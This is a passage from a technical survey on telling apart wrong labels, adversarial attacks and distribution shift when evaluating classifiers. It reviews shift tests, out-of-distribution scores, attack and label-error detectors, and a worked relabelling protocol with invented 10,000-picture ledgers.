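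*Exploring Memorization in Adversarial Training* (2021) similarly attributes the problem to labels that assign 100% to one class, which may be too confident for an attacked picture near the boundary. Two different models had the highest loss under attack on largely the same pictures (rank correlation 0.85), which suggests that the difficulty lies partly in the pictures.

Newer work attributes it partly to the network instead. Lee and Chung's *Toward Understanding Adversarial Distillation* (2026) studies training a small "student" network to match the class probabilities of a robust "teacher" on attacked pictures. More robust teachers often produce *less* robust students. To find out why, Lee and Chung trained 60 networks of each of four designs, using six training methods, and looked for training pictures that all 60 networks of a design got wrong at the point in training when each was most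 robust.

| Student design | CIFAR-10 training pictures that all 60 networks got wrong |
|---|---|
| MobileNet-V2 | 8,979 |
| ResNet-18 | 5,217 |
| WideResNet-28-10 | 1,697 |
| WideResNet-34-10 | 1,559 |

Larger networks fail on fewer pictures, so Lee and Chung conclude that the cause is limited capacity rather than corrupted data. This doesn't quite follow, because a larger network may also be better at memorising wrong labels. But a rough count supports their conclusion. If 0.8% of the 50,000 training labels are wrong, as in the test set, there are 400 wrong labels. These could account for at most 8% of ResNet-18's failures, but up to a quarter of WideResNet-34-10's.

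According to Lee and Chung, the harm comes from forcing a student model to make confident predictions about pictures it can't learn robustly. It can reach that confidence only by memorising accidental details, which an attacker can then exploit. Lee and Chung prove this for a simplified student that can't represent one of two useful features. When they replaced up to 20% of the learnable pictures with unlearnable ones in a CIFAR-10 test, robust overfitting grew worse under ordinary adversarial training and with a confident teacher, but not with a teacher whose predictions for the unlearnable pictures were uncertain.

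They then compared a high-confidence teacher model with a low-confidence one across five distillation methods. The robust accuracy of the high-confidence teacher's students fell by an average of 7.2 points from its peak, to 40.7% under AutoAttack. For the low-confidence teacher's students, it fell by 0.5 points, to 50.6%.

Dong and colleagues' remedy is similar, since they replace the copied labels with a trained network's probabilities. Softer labels should help whether the copied labels are wrong for the attacked pictures or are right but the student can't learn them, so the remedy's success doesn't show which explanation is correct. Both may be partly right, but only the first involves label noise as defined here, a disagreement between the recorded and the true label.

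### Noise in training labels and noise in test labels

Wrong labels change the classifier itself if they are in the training data, but only its score if they are in the test data. Scher and Trügler make a related distinction between how well a training method tolerates noisy training data and how well a trained classifier tolerates disturbed inputs.

If wrong test labels lower a network's measured robust accuracy from 70% to 68%, correcting them restores the score. But if wrong training labels have lowered its true robust accuracy from 70% to 50%, correcting the test labels can't recover those 20 points, because an attacker can still fool the network on those images. Recovering them would require correcting the training labels and retraining the network.

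Training and test labels often contain the same mistakes, and a network such as EVA-02 can then gain clean accuracy by repeating the mistakes it has learned. If fitting those mistakes also creates small regions of inputs that the network misclassifies, the same labels would make it easier to attack. The label errors would then raise clean accuracy and lower accuracy under attack, so a tester couldn't use either score in place of the other, even knowing that the cause was shared.

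## Detectors for attacked, unfamiliar and mislabelled examples

So far, people have separated the three kinds of error by hand, whether by tracing a snake photo to its photographer or by judging altered film reviews. Software that sorted errors by cause would be much cheaper. Several kinds of detector exist, but each computes a quantity that one cause tends to change and that other causes often change too, so none measures the cause of an error directly.

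### Comparing a batch with the training data

A two-sample test compares a batch of new pictures with a batch from the training distribution P to see whether they plausibly come from the same source. A common measure of the difference is the maximum mean discrepancy, or MMD. It needs a kernel k, a function that gives the similarity of two pictures a and b. The usual choice is k(a, b) = exp(−‖a − b‖²/σ), where σ sets the scale. It equals 1 for identical pictures and approaches 0 as they get farther apart. If X and X′ are random pictures from P, and Y and Y′ are random pictures from the new source Q, then

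MMD² = E[k(X, X′)] + E[k(Y, Y′)] − 2E[k(X, Y)]

The squared maximum mean discrepancy (MMD²) is the average similarity within the training batch, plus the average similarity within the new batch, minus twice the average similarity between the two. If those averages are 0.60, 0.58 and 0.55, MMD² is 0.08. To find out whether 0.08 is large, the tester repeatedly shuffles all the pictures into two random batches and recalculates MMD². If fewer than 5% of the shuffles give a value of at least 0.08, the tester reports a shift.

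The result depends heavily on how each picture is represented as numbers. In *Failing Loudly*, Rabanser, Günnemann and Lipton (2018) altered MNIST and CIFAR-10 pictures in various ways and compared several tests. One applied MMD to the features of an untrained network. Another instead compared the distribution of a trained classifier's probabilities, one class at a time.

| Change to the new batch of 1,000 pictures | MMD on untrained features: shifts detected | Classifier's probabilities: shifts detected |
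|---|---|---|
| Single-step attack, as on the panda | 40% | 83% |
| Small rotations, movements and zooms | 63% | 70% |
| Medium ones | 70% | 90% |
| Large ones | 87% | 97% |
| Fewer pictures of one class | 30% | 40% |

The shift tests flag both an attack and a harmless-looking rotation, so a detection doesn't identify the cause. It also doesn't show that the classifier has become less accurate. The tests flagged MNIST's official split, although its creators had mixed their two sources to prevent a shift, and the difference didn't harm the classifier. In another dataset, the training pictures showed objects from one side and the new pictures showed them from the other. The tests detected the change, but the classifier was as accurate as before.

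These tests also can't show whether a single picture is unfamiliar, and they are less likely to detect a shift that affects only a few pictures. With 1,000 pictures, the classifier-based test detected 84% of the shifts that affected every picture, but only 54% of those that affected one in ten. Wrong labels don't affect this test because it doesn't use labels.

Gao, Liu and colleagues (2020), in *Maximum Mean Discrepancy Test is Aware of Adversarial Attacks*, investigated why earlier researchers had found that MMD failed to detect attacks. With the kernel above applied to pixels, the test did miss batches of attacked CIFAR-10 pictures. It detected them once the kernel also compared features from one of the classifier's last layers, which an attack changes much more than it changes the pixels. Gao, Liu and colleagues also warn that ordinary shuffling gives too many false alarms when a batch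 contains several altered copies of the same picture, because those copies are not independent.

### Scoring one picture at a time

An out-of-distribution score rates a single picture by how foreign it seems to a trained classifier. One popular score is the classifier's confidence, or maximum softmax probability:

s(x) = max over c of p(c | x)

Here p(c | x) is the probability that the classifier gives to class c. Another is the Mahalanobis score, which uses the network's internal features z of the picture:

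s(x) = −min over c of (z − μ_c)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (z − μ_c)

It measures how far z is from the nearest class average μ_c. The covariance matrix Σ gives more weight to deviations in directions where the training pictures vary little. A low value of either score is suspicious.

Researchers usually evaluate such scores by AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. It is the probability that a random unfamiliar image gets a more suspicious score than a random ordinary one, so guessing gives 50% and perfect separation gives 100%.

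Li, Lu and colleagues (2025) argue in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* that no adjustment will make these scores reliable. A classifier trained on cats and dogs learns whatever features separate cats from dogs. An aeroplane may have one of those features, and the classifier will then be confident about it. Low confidence often means only that an ordinary picture is ambiguous. In their tests, confidence-based scores distinguished ImageNet pictures showing several classes from pictures of classes outside ImageNet with an AUROC of only about 60%. Across 14 networks, a threshold on such scores that accepted 95% of ordinary pictures also accepted, on average, more than 60% of pictures from outside classes.

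Those foreign pictures belong to no class on the list, whereas a sketch of a panda has a correct answer that a good classifier should give. The better a network copes with sketches, the less its confidence drops, and the less useful a confidence score is for detecting them. Training a network to be unsure about foreign pictures can also reduce its accuracy on shifted pictures of known classes, by more than 10% in one of their experiments.

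### Four inputs and four detectors

Detectors for adversarial examples look for traces of an attack, such as low confidence or an unusual combination of internal features. Label-error detectors such as confident learning also need the recorded label. The table lists the flags expected from each kind of detector.

| Input | Two-sample test | Out-of-distribution score | Attack detector | Label-error detector |
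|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attacked photograph, right label | Flags a batch with many of them, given suitable features | Depends on the attack | Flags it if the attack leaves the expected traces | Flags it if the attack changed the answer |
| Sketch, right label | Flags a batch with many of them | Sometimes flags it | May flag it for unusual features | Flags it if the network misreads it |
| Ordinary photograph, wrong label | No flag | No flag | No flag | Flags it, unless the network repeats the mistake |
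| Rare photograph, right label | Flags a batch only if it has unusually many | Often flags it | May flag it for low confidence | Flags it if the network misreads it |

The label-error detector can flag all four, since any confident prediction that differs from the label looks like a labelling mistake. For the same reason, strict failure screens pick up many wrong labels along with hard images.

Even combined, the detectors can fail to distinguish an attacked example from a mislabelled one. Suppose an attack makes a network classify a correctly labelled photograph of a panda as "gibbon", with high confidence and a normal out-of-distribution score. Another photograph shows a gibbon but is labelled "panda", and the network classifies it as "gibbon", also with high confidence and a normal score. A rule that uses only the label, prediction, confidence and score has to treat the two alike, although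 the prediction is wrong in the first case and the label is wrong in the second. A person can tell them apart immediately by looking at the photographs.

Seedat, Imrie and van der Schaar (2024), in *Dissecting Sample Hardness*, tested 13 methods for finding difficult training examples, including confident-learning software. They planted three types of example in MNIST and CIFAR-10: mislabelled pictures, pictures from outside the distribution, and valid but rare views, such as an object partly out of the frame. Plausible label errors (a car labelled "truck") and rare views were much harder to find than random label errors and pictures from an unrelated dataset, but are probably more common in a real test set. Seedat and colleagues state that the methods can't identify which type of difficulty a dataset contains. The type matters because a wrong label needs correcting, while a rare valid picture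 should stay and may be a reason to collect more like it.

### Sorting ordinary, foreign and attacked texts

Chiang and Lee (2022), in *Understanding, Detecting, and Separating Out-of-Distribution Samples and Adversarial Samples in Text Classification*, tried to sort inputs into more than two groups. They used classifiers based on the language model BERT, each trained on long film reviews (IMDB), short film reviews (SST-2) or news articles (AG-News). For each classifier, the out-of-distribution texts came from the other two datasets or from restaurant reviews on Yelp. The attacked texts came from four word-replacement attacks, and all of them had fooled the classifier. Most comparisons used 500 texts of each kind.

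Foreign texts looked unusual from the first of BERT's 12 layers. Attacked texts looked ordinary until about the tenth, presumably because replacing a few words with synonyms leaves the topic and style intact. The sorting therefore has two stages:

1. Compute a score much like the Mahalanobis score from the second layer's features. If it is too low, call the text foreign.
2. Otherwise, look at the classifier's confidence in its answer. If it is too low, call the text attacked, and if not, call it ordinary.

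Each stage did well on its own, with an AUROC of 86% to 100% for the first and 75% to 98% for the second. In the comparisons with 500 texts of each kind, Chiang and Lee ran the stages together and put 53% to 91% of the texts in the right group, compared with 33% for guessing. The worst result was for news articles mixed with Yelp reviews and articles altered by the attack BAE.

They set each threshold to flag 5% of ordinary texts, so around 90% of ordinary texts should end up in the right group. An overall accuracy of 53% then implies that only about a third of the foreign and attacked texts were sorted correctly. False alarms are also a bigger problem outside the experiment, where ordinary texts are usually far more common. If 200 of 10,000 texts were foreign or attacked, the first stage alone would flag about 490 ordinary ones.

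Even perfect sorting would show only where each text came from, not whether the classifier labelled it correctly. A film-review classifier may be right about a Yelp review, since both tasks involve telling praise from complaint. BAE often changes what a review means to readers, so the classifier's new answer may be correct for some texts counted here as successful attacks.

### Out-of-distribution scores on attacked pictures

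The second stage works because these classifiers are usually unsure about attacked texts. Attacked pictures can instead make a classifier confident. In *Deciphering the Definition of Adversarial Robustness for Post-hoc OOD Detectors*, Lorenz, Fernandez and colleagues (2024) tested 16 out-of-distribution detectors that work with an already trained classifier. They attacked a ResNet-50 on ImageNet with PGD and the single-step attack, each with a budget of 4/255, and with DeepFool, which looks for the smallest change that alters the classifier's answer. The table gives the AUROC for telling attacked pictures from clean ones.

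| Detector | PGD | Single step | DeepFool |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum softmax probability | 4.1% | 70.5% | 60.8% |
| Energy score, based on the size of the logits | 0.1% | 74.4% | 63.8% |
| Distance to the nearest training pictures | 55.7% | 68.4% | 58.1% |
| Mahalanobis score | 99.95% | 52.9% | 49.2% |
| Relative Mahalanobis score | 95.2% | 73.3% | 65.1% |

Twelve of the 16 detectors had an AUROC below 6% under PGD, which is much worse than guessing. They nearly always rated attacked pictures as more ordinary than clean ones. PGD keeps increasing the loss after the answer has changed, so the network probably ends up with very high confidence in its wrong answer. DeepFool and the word-replacement attacks are designed only to change the answer, which tends to leave the classifier with low confidence.

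Reversing the energy score, so that it flags inputs that look too ordinary, would help only against PGD. The reversed score would have an AUROC of about 26% on the single-step attack, and it would miss the unfamiliar images that the detector was built to find. The Mahalanobis score is nearly perfect on PGD and no better than guessing on the other two attacks. So a detector's result on one attack does not reliably predict its result on another, even when none of the attacks is designed to evade the detector.

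### Why detecting attacks is nearly as hard as resisting them

A real attacker may well take the detector into account, but developers have often tested detectors only against attackers unaware of them, so the published results make those detectors look better than they are. *Detecting Adversarial Examples Is (Nearly) As Hard As Classifying Them* (Tramèr, 2021) gives a way to recognise such results without running any attacks.

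Let a detector be a classifier that may also reject an input. It is robust on a picture x at budget ε if it classifies x correctly and, for every x′ within ε of x, either rejects x′ or gives the right class. Tramèr proves that anyone who has such a detector can build an ordinary classifier, with no option to reject, that is just as robust at budget ε/2:

1. An attacker moves x by at most ε/2, to x′.
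2. If the detector accepts x′, the new classifier returns the detector's answer. Otherwise, it searches all pictures within ε/2 of x′ for one that the detector accepts. There is at least one, because x itself is close enough.
3. Any picture found this way is within ε/2 of x′, which is within ε/2 of x, so it is within ε of x.
4. The detector accepts this picture and is robust at ε, so its answer is the right class for x.

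The same idea underlies error-correcting codes, where a code that can detect n errors can correct half as many. Conversely, a classifier that is robust at ε/2 yields a detector that is robust at ε. The detector rejects x′ whenever the classifier gives some picture within ε/2 of x′ a different label from x′ itself.

The search in step 2 is intractable for a neural network, so the theorem doesn't provide a usable classifier, and fast detection could still be easier than fast classification. Tramèr doubts that this possibility matters much, because the construction needs no additional training data and the evidence at the time suggested that lack of data limits robustness more than lack of computing power. That evidence isn't conclusive, but nobody has shown how to gain much robustness from a slow search at test time.

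Tramèr then converted the published results of 14 detectors into the robust accuracy they imply for a classifier. For 12 of them, this was far above the best known robust accuracy. One CIFAR-10 detector's results implied a classifier with 75% robust accuracy at an ℓ2 budget of 1.45, where the best real one had 30%. Most of the 14 had been tested only against fixed attacks, and other researchers later broke many of the detectors. For one MNIST detector, the budget was larger than the average distance from a digit to the nearest digit of another class. An attacker with that budget could replace a 3 with a genuine 8, leaving no alteration to detect.

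Certified results fit the theorem closely. The best certified classifier in the comparison had 39% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 at 4/255, and the best certified detector had 37% at 8/255. Letting a model reject inputs therefore seems to about double the perturbation size it can withstand at similar accuracy, which is useful but much less than the early detection papers claimed. The theorem also covers only attacks that stay within a set distance of the original input, so it has no bearing on how hard it is to recognise a sketch.

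### Choosing what people should inspect

A detector that can't determine the cause of an error can still help people decide which images to check first. When it is used this way, a false alarm wastes a little of a reviewer's time but doesn't distort a score.

Rabanser and colleagues trained a second classifier to tell new pictures from training pictures, then ranked the new ones by how confidently it classified them as new. On MNIST, many of the top-ranked digits were sixes. The researchers found that the training sixes lean slightly to the right, while the test sixes are more open and centred, a difference that a p-value alone would not have revealed.

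They also suggest having people label the top-ranked pictures and checking the original classifier's answers against those labels. In their experiments, labelling between 0.1% and 1% of the pictures was enough to separate harmful shifts from harmless ones. The check works better as a warning than as an estimate of the classifier's accuracy on the whole batch, because the top-ranked pictures are the strangest ones and the classifier may do much better on the rest.

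Label-error detectors can direct people's attention in the same way. But people still need to check some unflagged pictures, because the expert review by Northcutt and colleagues implies that most of ImageNet's label problems are in unflagged pictures.

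## An evaluation that separates the three kinds of error

Detectors can suggest which pictures to inspect, but people still have to work out what went wrong with each one. A tester who plans for that work in advance can report separately how much wrong labels, attacks and a change of source each lower a classifier's score. The steps are:

1. Fix the threat model and the scoring rule before seeing any results.
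2. Relabel the pictures the classifier gets wrong and a random sample of those it gets right, or the whole test set if it is small enough.
3. Attack the classifier against the corrected labels.
4. Ask people who don't know the old labels what the attacked pictures show.
5. As a control, repeat the test with random changes of the same size.
6. Relabel the shifted test set by the same protocol as the original one.
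7. Report each score with an interval, next to the uncorrected score.

### Rules to settle in advance

The threat model has to state the attacker's goal, the attacker's knowledge and the allowed changes. Carlini and colleagues add that testers should stay within a defence's stated threat model. If a defence is claimed to resist ℓ2 changes of up to 1.5, a successful ℓ∞ attack is useful to know about but doesn't refute the claim.

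The scoring rule has to cover pictures with several valid labels. If a picture shows a desk and a monitor, an attack that changes the answer from "desk" to "monitor" hasn't caused an error. A standard attack stops there, so it never looks for a real one. The tester can fix this by having the attack maximise

(highest logit of any invalid class) − (highest logit of any valid class)

The classifier is wrong only when this is positive.

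The rule also has to cover pictures whose label the judges can't settle. Corrected accuracy, as Northcutt and colleagues define it, leaves them out. In its guidance on diagnostic tests, the US Food and Drug Administration advises against leaving out unclear results. One option it gives is to calculate the results twice, counting the unclear ones first as positive and then as negative. For a classifier, the tester could count the unclear pictures all as right and then all as wrong. With 100 unclear pictures out of 10,000, the two scores would differ by one percentage point.

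### A ledger of 10,000 pictures

In this invented example, judges have relabelled a whole test set and found 300 wrong labels. The tester has attacked the classifier twice, once against the recorded labels and once against the corrected ones.

| | 9,700 pictures with right labels | 300 pictures with wrong labels | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean answer matches the recorded label | 9,280 | 50 | 93.3% |
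| Clean answer matches the corrected label | 9,280 | 220 | 95.0% |
| Survives attack against the recorded label | 6,900 | 10 | 69.1% |
| Survives attack against the corrected label | 6,900 | 160 | 70.6% |

On the other 30 mislabelled pictures, the clean answer matches neither label. Correcting the labels raises clean accuracy by 1.7 points and robust accuracy by 1.5.

The tester couldn't have calculated this from the share of wrong labels alone. With 3% wrong labels and ten classes, the formula for uniform noise turns the observed 93.3% into 96.2%, which is 1.2 points too high. The formula works only if the classifier is equally accurate on mislabelled and correctly labelled pictures, but this classifier is right about 73% of the former and 96% of the latter. Such a gap is plausible, since pictures that confuse labellers often confuse classifiers too.

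Rescoring the old attack results with the new labels doesn't work either. AutoAttack skips any picture if the classifier's answer on the unaltered picture differs from the label, so it never altered the 220 mislabelled pictures that the classifier got right. Rescoring would count all 220 as robust and give a robust accuracy of at least 71.2%. Under a new attack against the corrected labels, the classifier gets only 160 of them right.

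### Why relabelling only the failures inflates the score

Many testers would recheck the labels of only the pictures the classifier got wrong. This can turn counted errors into correct answers, but it misses the pictures where the classifier gets credit for repeating a wrong label, because those are counted as successes.

The classifier in the ledger has 670 failures against the recorded labels. Judges recheck these failures and find that the classifier was right on 220 of them, which raises its score from 93.3% to 95.5%. The new score is half a point too high because it still counts as correct the 50 pictures on which the classifier repeated the wrong label.

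The bias depends on the classifier, so it can also hide differences between classifiers. Suppose classifier B does exactly as well as classifier A, the one in the ledger, on correctly labelled pictures but has learned more of the labellers' mistakes.

| | Classifier A | Classifier B |
|---|---|---|
| Gives the true label on mislabelled pictures | 220 | 120 |
| Gives the recorded label on them | 50 | 150 |
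| Accuracy against recorded labels | 93.3% | 94.3% |
| Accuracy after relabelling only the failures | 95.5% | 95.5% |
| Accuracy after relabelling everything | 95.0% | 94.0% |

Relabelling only the failures makes the two look equally good, although A is one point better. The lenient scoring in Guo's test of ImageNet-Hard has the same effect, since it accepts either the old or the new label.

Medical statisticians call this practice discrepant resolution. They compare a new diagnostic test with an imperfect older one, then use a third test to settle only the disagreements. In the FDA's example, the two tests agree on 211 of 220 people, or 95.9%. The third test agrees with the new one in eight of the nine disagreements, which raises the apparent agreement to 219, or 99.5%. But both tests are wrong about seven of the people they agree on, and the new test is right about only 212 people, or 96.4%.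 The FDA points out that even settling the disagreements by coin toss would raise the apparent agreement. *The American Society for Microbiology collaboration with the CDC*, a paper on evidence in laboratory medicine, also gives discrepant testing as an example of how bias arises.

Hawkins, Garrett and Stephenson (1999), in *Some Issues in Resolution using an Imperfect Gold Standard*, show that the resolved figures are always higher than the original ones but not always further from the truth. In the ledger, relabelling the failures moves classifier A's score closer to the truth, from 1.7 points too low to 0.5 too high, but moves B's further away, from 0.3 points too high to 1.5 too high.

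Their remedy is to recheck a random sample of the agreements too, and weight the results. Suppose judges relabel all 670 of A's failures and 1,000 of its 9,330 successes, and find five wrong labels among the successes. Each of those five represents 9.33 pictures, so about 47 of the successes are probably errors. The classifier's estimated accuracy is (9,330 + 220 − 47) / 10,000, or 95.0%, with a 95% interval from about 94.4% to 95.3%. To estimate robust accuracy, the tester attacks the audited pictures against their corrected labels and weights the results the same way.

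Such a sample can also save work. In an invented example by Hawkins and colleagues, rechecking 200 specimens from each of the four combinations of test results gives an estimate about as precise as rechecking 1,450 specimens chosen without regard to those results.

Testers often use the models they are testing to choose which examples to relabel. *WhoSaidIt* (2026), a benchmark for inferring facts about a speaker from text, oversampled cases where the language model Claude 3.7 Sonnet disagreed with the original labels. People relabelled these cases, and the resulting benchmark was used to evaluate Claude and other models. The primary annotators didn't see Claude's answers at first, so the answers couldn't directly sway their initial labels. But Claude's disagreements still affected which cases were selected, a caveat that *WhoSaidIt* attaches to Claude's scores.

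### How many labels to check

Lin, Krever and colleagues (2026), in *Not All Mislabels Are Equal*, developed a method for checking the labels that matter most to the final score. They sort records into groups, for example by label and camera, and use the checks made so far to predict how often each group's labels are wrong. They then check more records from groups that are large or hard to predict. To correct for this uneven sampling, they give more weight to records with a lower chance of selection, so poor predictions make the estimate less precise but don't bias it.

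In a test on 33,403 wildlife records from Kenya, the method took a median of 603 expert checks to estimate the share of wrong labels to within two percentage points, compared with 4,021 for an earlier method with the same kind of guarantee. Both methods let the auditor look at the interval after every check and stop once it is narrow enough. Stopping this way with an ordinary interval would make the stated confidence too high.

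A margin of error of two points would be too coarse for the ledger, where correcting the labels changes the scores by less than two points. With simple random sampling and 3% wrong labels, an auditor would need to check about 1,000 of the 10,000 pictures for a margin of one point, and about 3,100 for half a point.

### Judging pictures without the old label

People tend to accept a suggested label. *Label Smarter, Not Harder* (2023) calls this the default effect and reports that it causes a significant bias on several image datasets. In *Object Detection Benchmarks are Incomplete*, Penquitt, Klees and colleagues (2026) measured the effect by having people classify some objects with a suggested label and others without one. The bias was evident for the everyday photographs in Pascal VOC and for kitchen objects in COCO, but weak or absent for the street scenes in KITTI. A statistical correction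 removed up to about half of the bias.

Hiding the old label is therefore safer than correcting for its influence later. Judges can choose from the full list when there are ten classes, but with 1,000 they need suggestions, or they will overlook valid classes. In that case, the tester can show several candidates in random order, including the old label and the classifier's answer, without saying which is which.

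A judge who knows that an attacked picture used to show a horse will probably find traces of one. The tester should mix attacked, clean and randomly changed pictures, and show each judge only one version of any picture, since someone who has seen the clean horse may recognise it in the attacked version. Judges should also see some attacked pictures on which the classifier kept its answer, since the attack may have changed their true class too.

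### Random changes of the same size

Carlini and colleagues recommend checking the attack with random noise. For each picture, the tester tries at least 10,000 random changes within the budget. If any of them causes an error that the attack missed, the attack needs improvement.

Comparing an attack with random changes of the same size also shows how much of the damage comes from the direction of the change and how much from its size. Noise drawn uniformly between −8/255 and 8/255 has the same ℓ∞ limit as a change of exactly 8/255 to every pixel value, but its typical ℓ2 size is only about 58% as large. A better control randomly flips the sign of the attack's change to each pixel value, which preserves the ℓ∞ and ℓ2 sizes exactly, apart from clipping at black and white.

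Suppose such random changes lower the accuracy of the classifier in the ledger from 95.0% to 94.6%, while the attack lowers it to 70.6%. Nearly all of the 24.4-point drop under attack then comes from the direction the attacker chose.

The random changes also serve as a control for the judges. The attack in the ledger succeeds on 9,500 − 7,060 = 2,440 pictures that the classifier had classified correctly. Suppose the judges no longer see the true class in 500 of the attacked versions and 73 of the randomly changed ones. The direction of the attack then accounts for roughly 427 of the 500. The other 73 or so may be hard to recognise after any change of that size, or even when unchanged. Showing the judges the clean versions would distinguish these two cases.

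### Scoring the invalid examples

Whatever their cause, all 500 pictures are invalid adversarial examples, so we can give only a range for robust accuracy against valid attacks. It is 70.6% if a valid attack also exists for all of them, and 75.6%, or (7,060 + 500) / 10,000, if none exists.

Dropping the 500 pictures gives 7,060 / 9,500, or 74.3%. Neither this figure nor the 79.49% that Bartoldson and colleagues report for their CIFAR-10 network estimates where in the range the true value lies. The FDA warns of a similar effect in medicine, where leaving out difficult cases makes a test look better than it is.

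*From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy* (2026) calls limits like 70.6% and 75.6% identification bounds, meaning that the values between them remain possible given what people have checked. Unlike a confidence interval, this range wouldn't narrow with a larger test set, but a new search for valid attacks on the 500 pictures could narrow it. The bounds also depend on the attack's strength, and a stronger attack could lower both.

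### Relabelling the shifted set

Suppose the same classifier scores 85.0% on a shifted test set with its recorded labels and 88.5% after relabelling. The apparent effect of the shift depends on which of the two sets the judges have relabelled:

| | Shifted set, recorded labels (85.0%) | Shifted set, corrected labels (88.5%) |
|---|---|---|
| Original set, recorded labels (93.3%) | 8.3 points | 4.8 points |
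| Original set, corrected labels (95.0%) | 10.0 points | 6.5 points |

Relabelling both sets reduces the drop from 8.3 to 6.5 points. Relabelling only the shifted set would make the classifier look much more robust than it is, and relabelling only the original set would make it look less robust than it is.

The protocol has to be the same for both sets, including the number of judges, their instructions and how willing they are to add further labels. The safest way to ensure this is to shuffle the two sets together, as in the comparison of models with trained people on ImageNet and ImageNet-V2. The number of judges also matters when their votes decide which pictures are included. When Engstrom and colleagues simulated building ImageNet-V2 with five workers per picture instead of ten, the accuracy drop grew from 12 to 14 points.

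### Why the parts do not simply add up

It is tempting to present the result as a sum, with so many points lost to labels and so many to shift. The classifier scores 95.0% on the original set with correct labels and 85.0% on the shifted set with its recorded ones, a difference of 10 points. We can get from one score to the other in two ways:

| Order | Points lost to shift | Points lost to wrong labels |
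|---|---|---|
| Change the pictures, then the labels | 95.0 − 88.5 = 6.5 | 88.5 − 85.0 = 3.5 |
| Change the labels, then the pictures | 93.3 − 85.0 = 8.3 | 95.0 − 93.3 = 1.7 |

Both rows add up to 10 points but divide them differently. Wrong labels lower the score by 1.7 points on the original set and 3.5 on the shifted one. The extra 1.8 points appear only when the shift and the wrong labels occur together, and each order adds them to the effect of whichever change comes last.

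The order also matters for attacks. Accuracy falls from 95.0% on clean pictures with correct labels to 69.1% on attacked pictures with recorded labels. The attack accounts for 24.4 points of that drop if it comes before the switch to recorded labels and 24.2 if it comes after. The difference is small here because wrong labels have nearly the same effect with and without the attack.

Correcting the labels first also matters when people judge attacked pictures. If the picture of a sidewinder labelled "Saharan horned viper" still clearly shows a sidewinder after an attack, a judge will say so. A tester who hasn't yet corrected the label would conclude that the picture no longer shows its class, and count a wrong label as an invalid adversarial example. This could happen to as many as 290 pictures in the ledger, the mislabelled ones that fail under attack when scored against the recorded labels.

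Statisticians have several ways of dividing up such differences. *Why did the Model Fail?* (2022) uses Shapley values, which average each cause's contribution over every order in which the causes could be introduced. Applied to the 10 points above, this method attributes 7.4 to shift and 2.6 to wrong labels. *Diagnosing Model Performance Under Distribution Shift* (2023) separates a change in the inputs from a change in how labels depend on inputs. It measures the second change on a common distribution of inputs, so that both sides of the comparison involve the same kinds of picture. *A hierarchical decomposition for explaining ML performance discrepancies* (2024) relates splits of this kind to the Oaxaca–Blinder decomposition, which economists use to explain disparities between groups.

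Averaging is a fair way to divide the total drop among its causes, but a tester usually wants to know how the classifier will do on new pictures. Recorded labels don't affect whether its answers there are correct, so the 6.5-point drop between corrected scores is more useful. Reporting all four scores lets readers work out any of the splits.

### Intervals

If the 10,000 pictures are a random sample from their source, the corrected clean accuracy is 95.0% ± 0.4 points. If the shifted set is equally large, the drop is 6.5 ± 0.8 points. The estimated effect of correcting the labels, 1.7 ± 0.3 points, is more precise because both scores come from the same pictures and only 270 of them change between right and wrong.

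For robust accuracy under valid attacks, the tester has to combine the identification bounds with sampling error. Extending each bound outward by its own margin of error gives a range of roughly 69.7% to 76.4%.

These intervals apply to future pictures from the same source. Lin and colleagues instead estimate the score on one fixed dataset, so their uncertainty disappears once experts have checked every label. Neither interval accounts for mistakes that the judges share, such as mistaking a sidewinder for a viper.

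### What published checklists include

Carlini and colleagues wrote the main checklist for attacks. The FDA's guidance covers imperfect reference labels but not classifiers under attack. Guo makes recommendations for benchmarks made up of model failures.

| Step | Carlini and colleagues | FDA | Guo |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rules in advance | Threat model | Description of the comparison method | – |
| Label checks | – | Recheck some agreements as well as disagreements | Report accuracy on original and corrected labels |
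| Attack against corrected labels | – | – | – |
| People judge attacked pictures | – | – | – |
| Random changes | Yes, as a check on the attack | – | – |
| Shifted data | Corruptions, rotations and noise, for general-purpose defences | Cases that represent the intended use | – |
| Intervals | – | Yes | Yes, in a proposed audit tool |

None of the three includes running attacks against corrected labels or having people judge the attacked pictures. Bartoldson and colleagues do propose having people identify invalid pictures so that benchmarks can remove them. Spratling recommends testing every classifier on clean, corrupted and attacked pictures, as well as unrecognisable pictures and pictures from unknown classes. These tests cover both attacks and distribution shift, but not mislabelled pictures.

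*Learning to Defend by Learning to Attack* (2018) answers the checklist by Carlini and colleagues point by point in an appendix, and includes a random search among its attacks. But its answer on the threat model is mainly that the defence has no attack detector and doesn't mask gradients, which describes the defence rather than the attacker. Carlini and colleagues warn against following their list mechanically, because a completely ineffective defence could satisfy every item on it.
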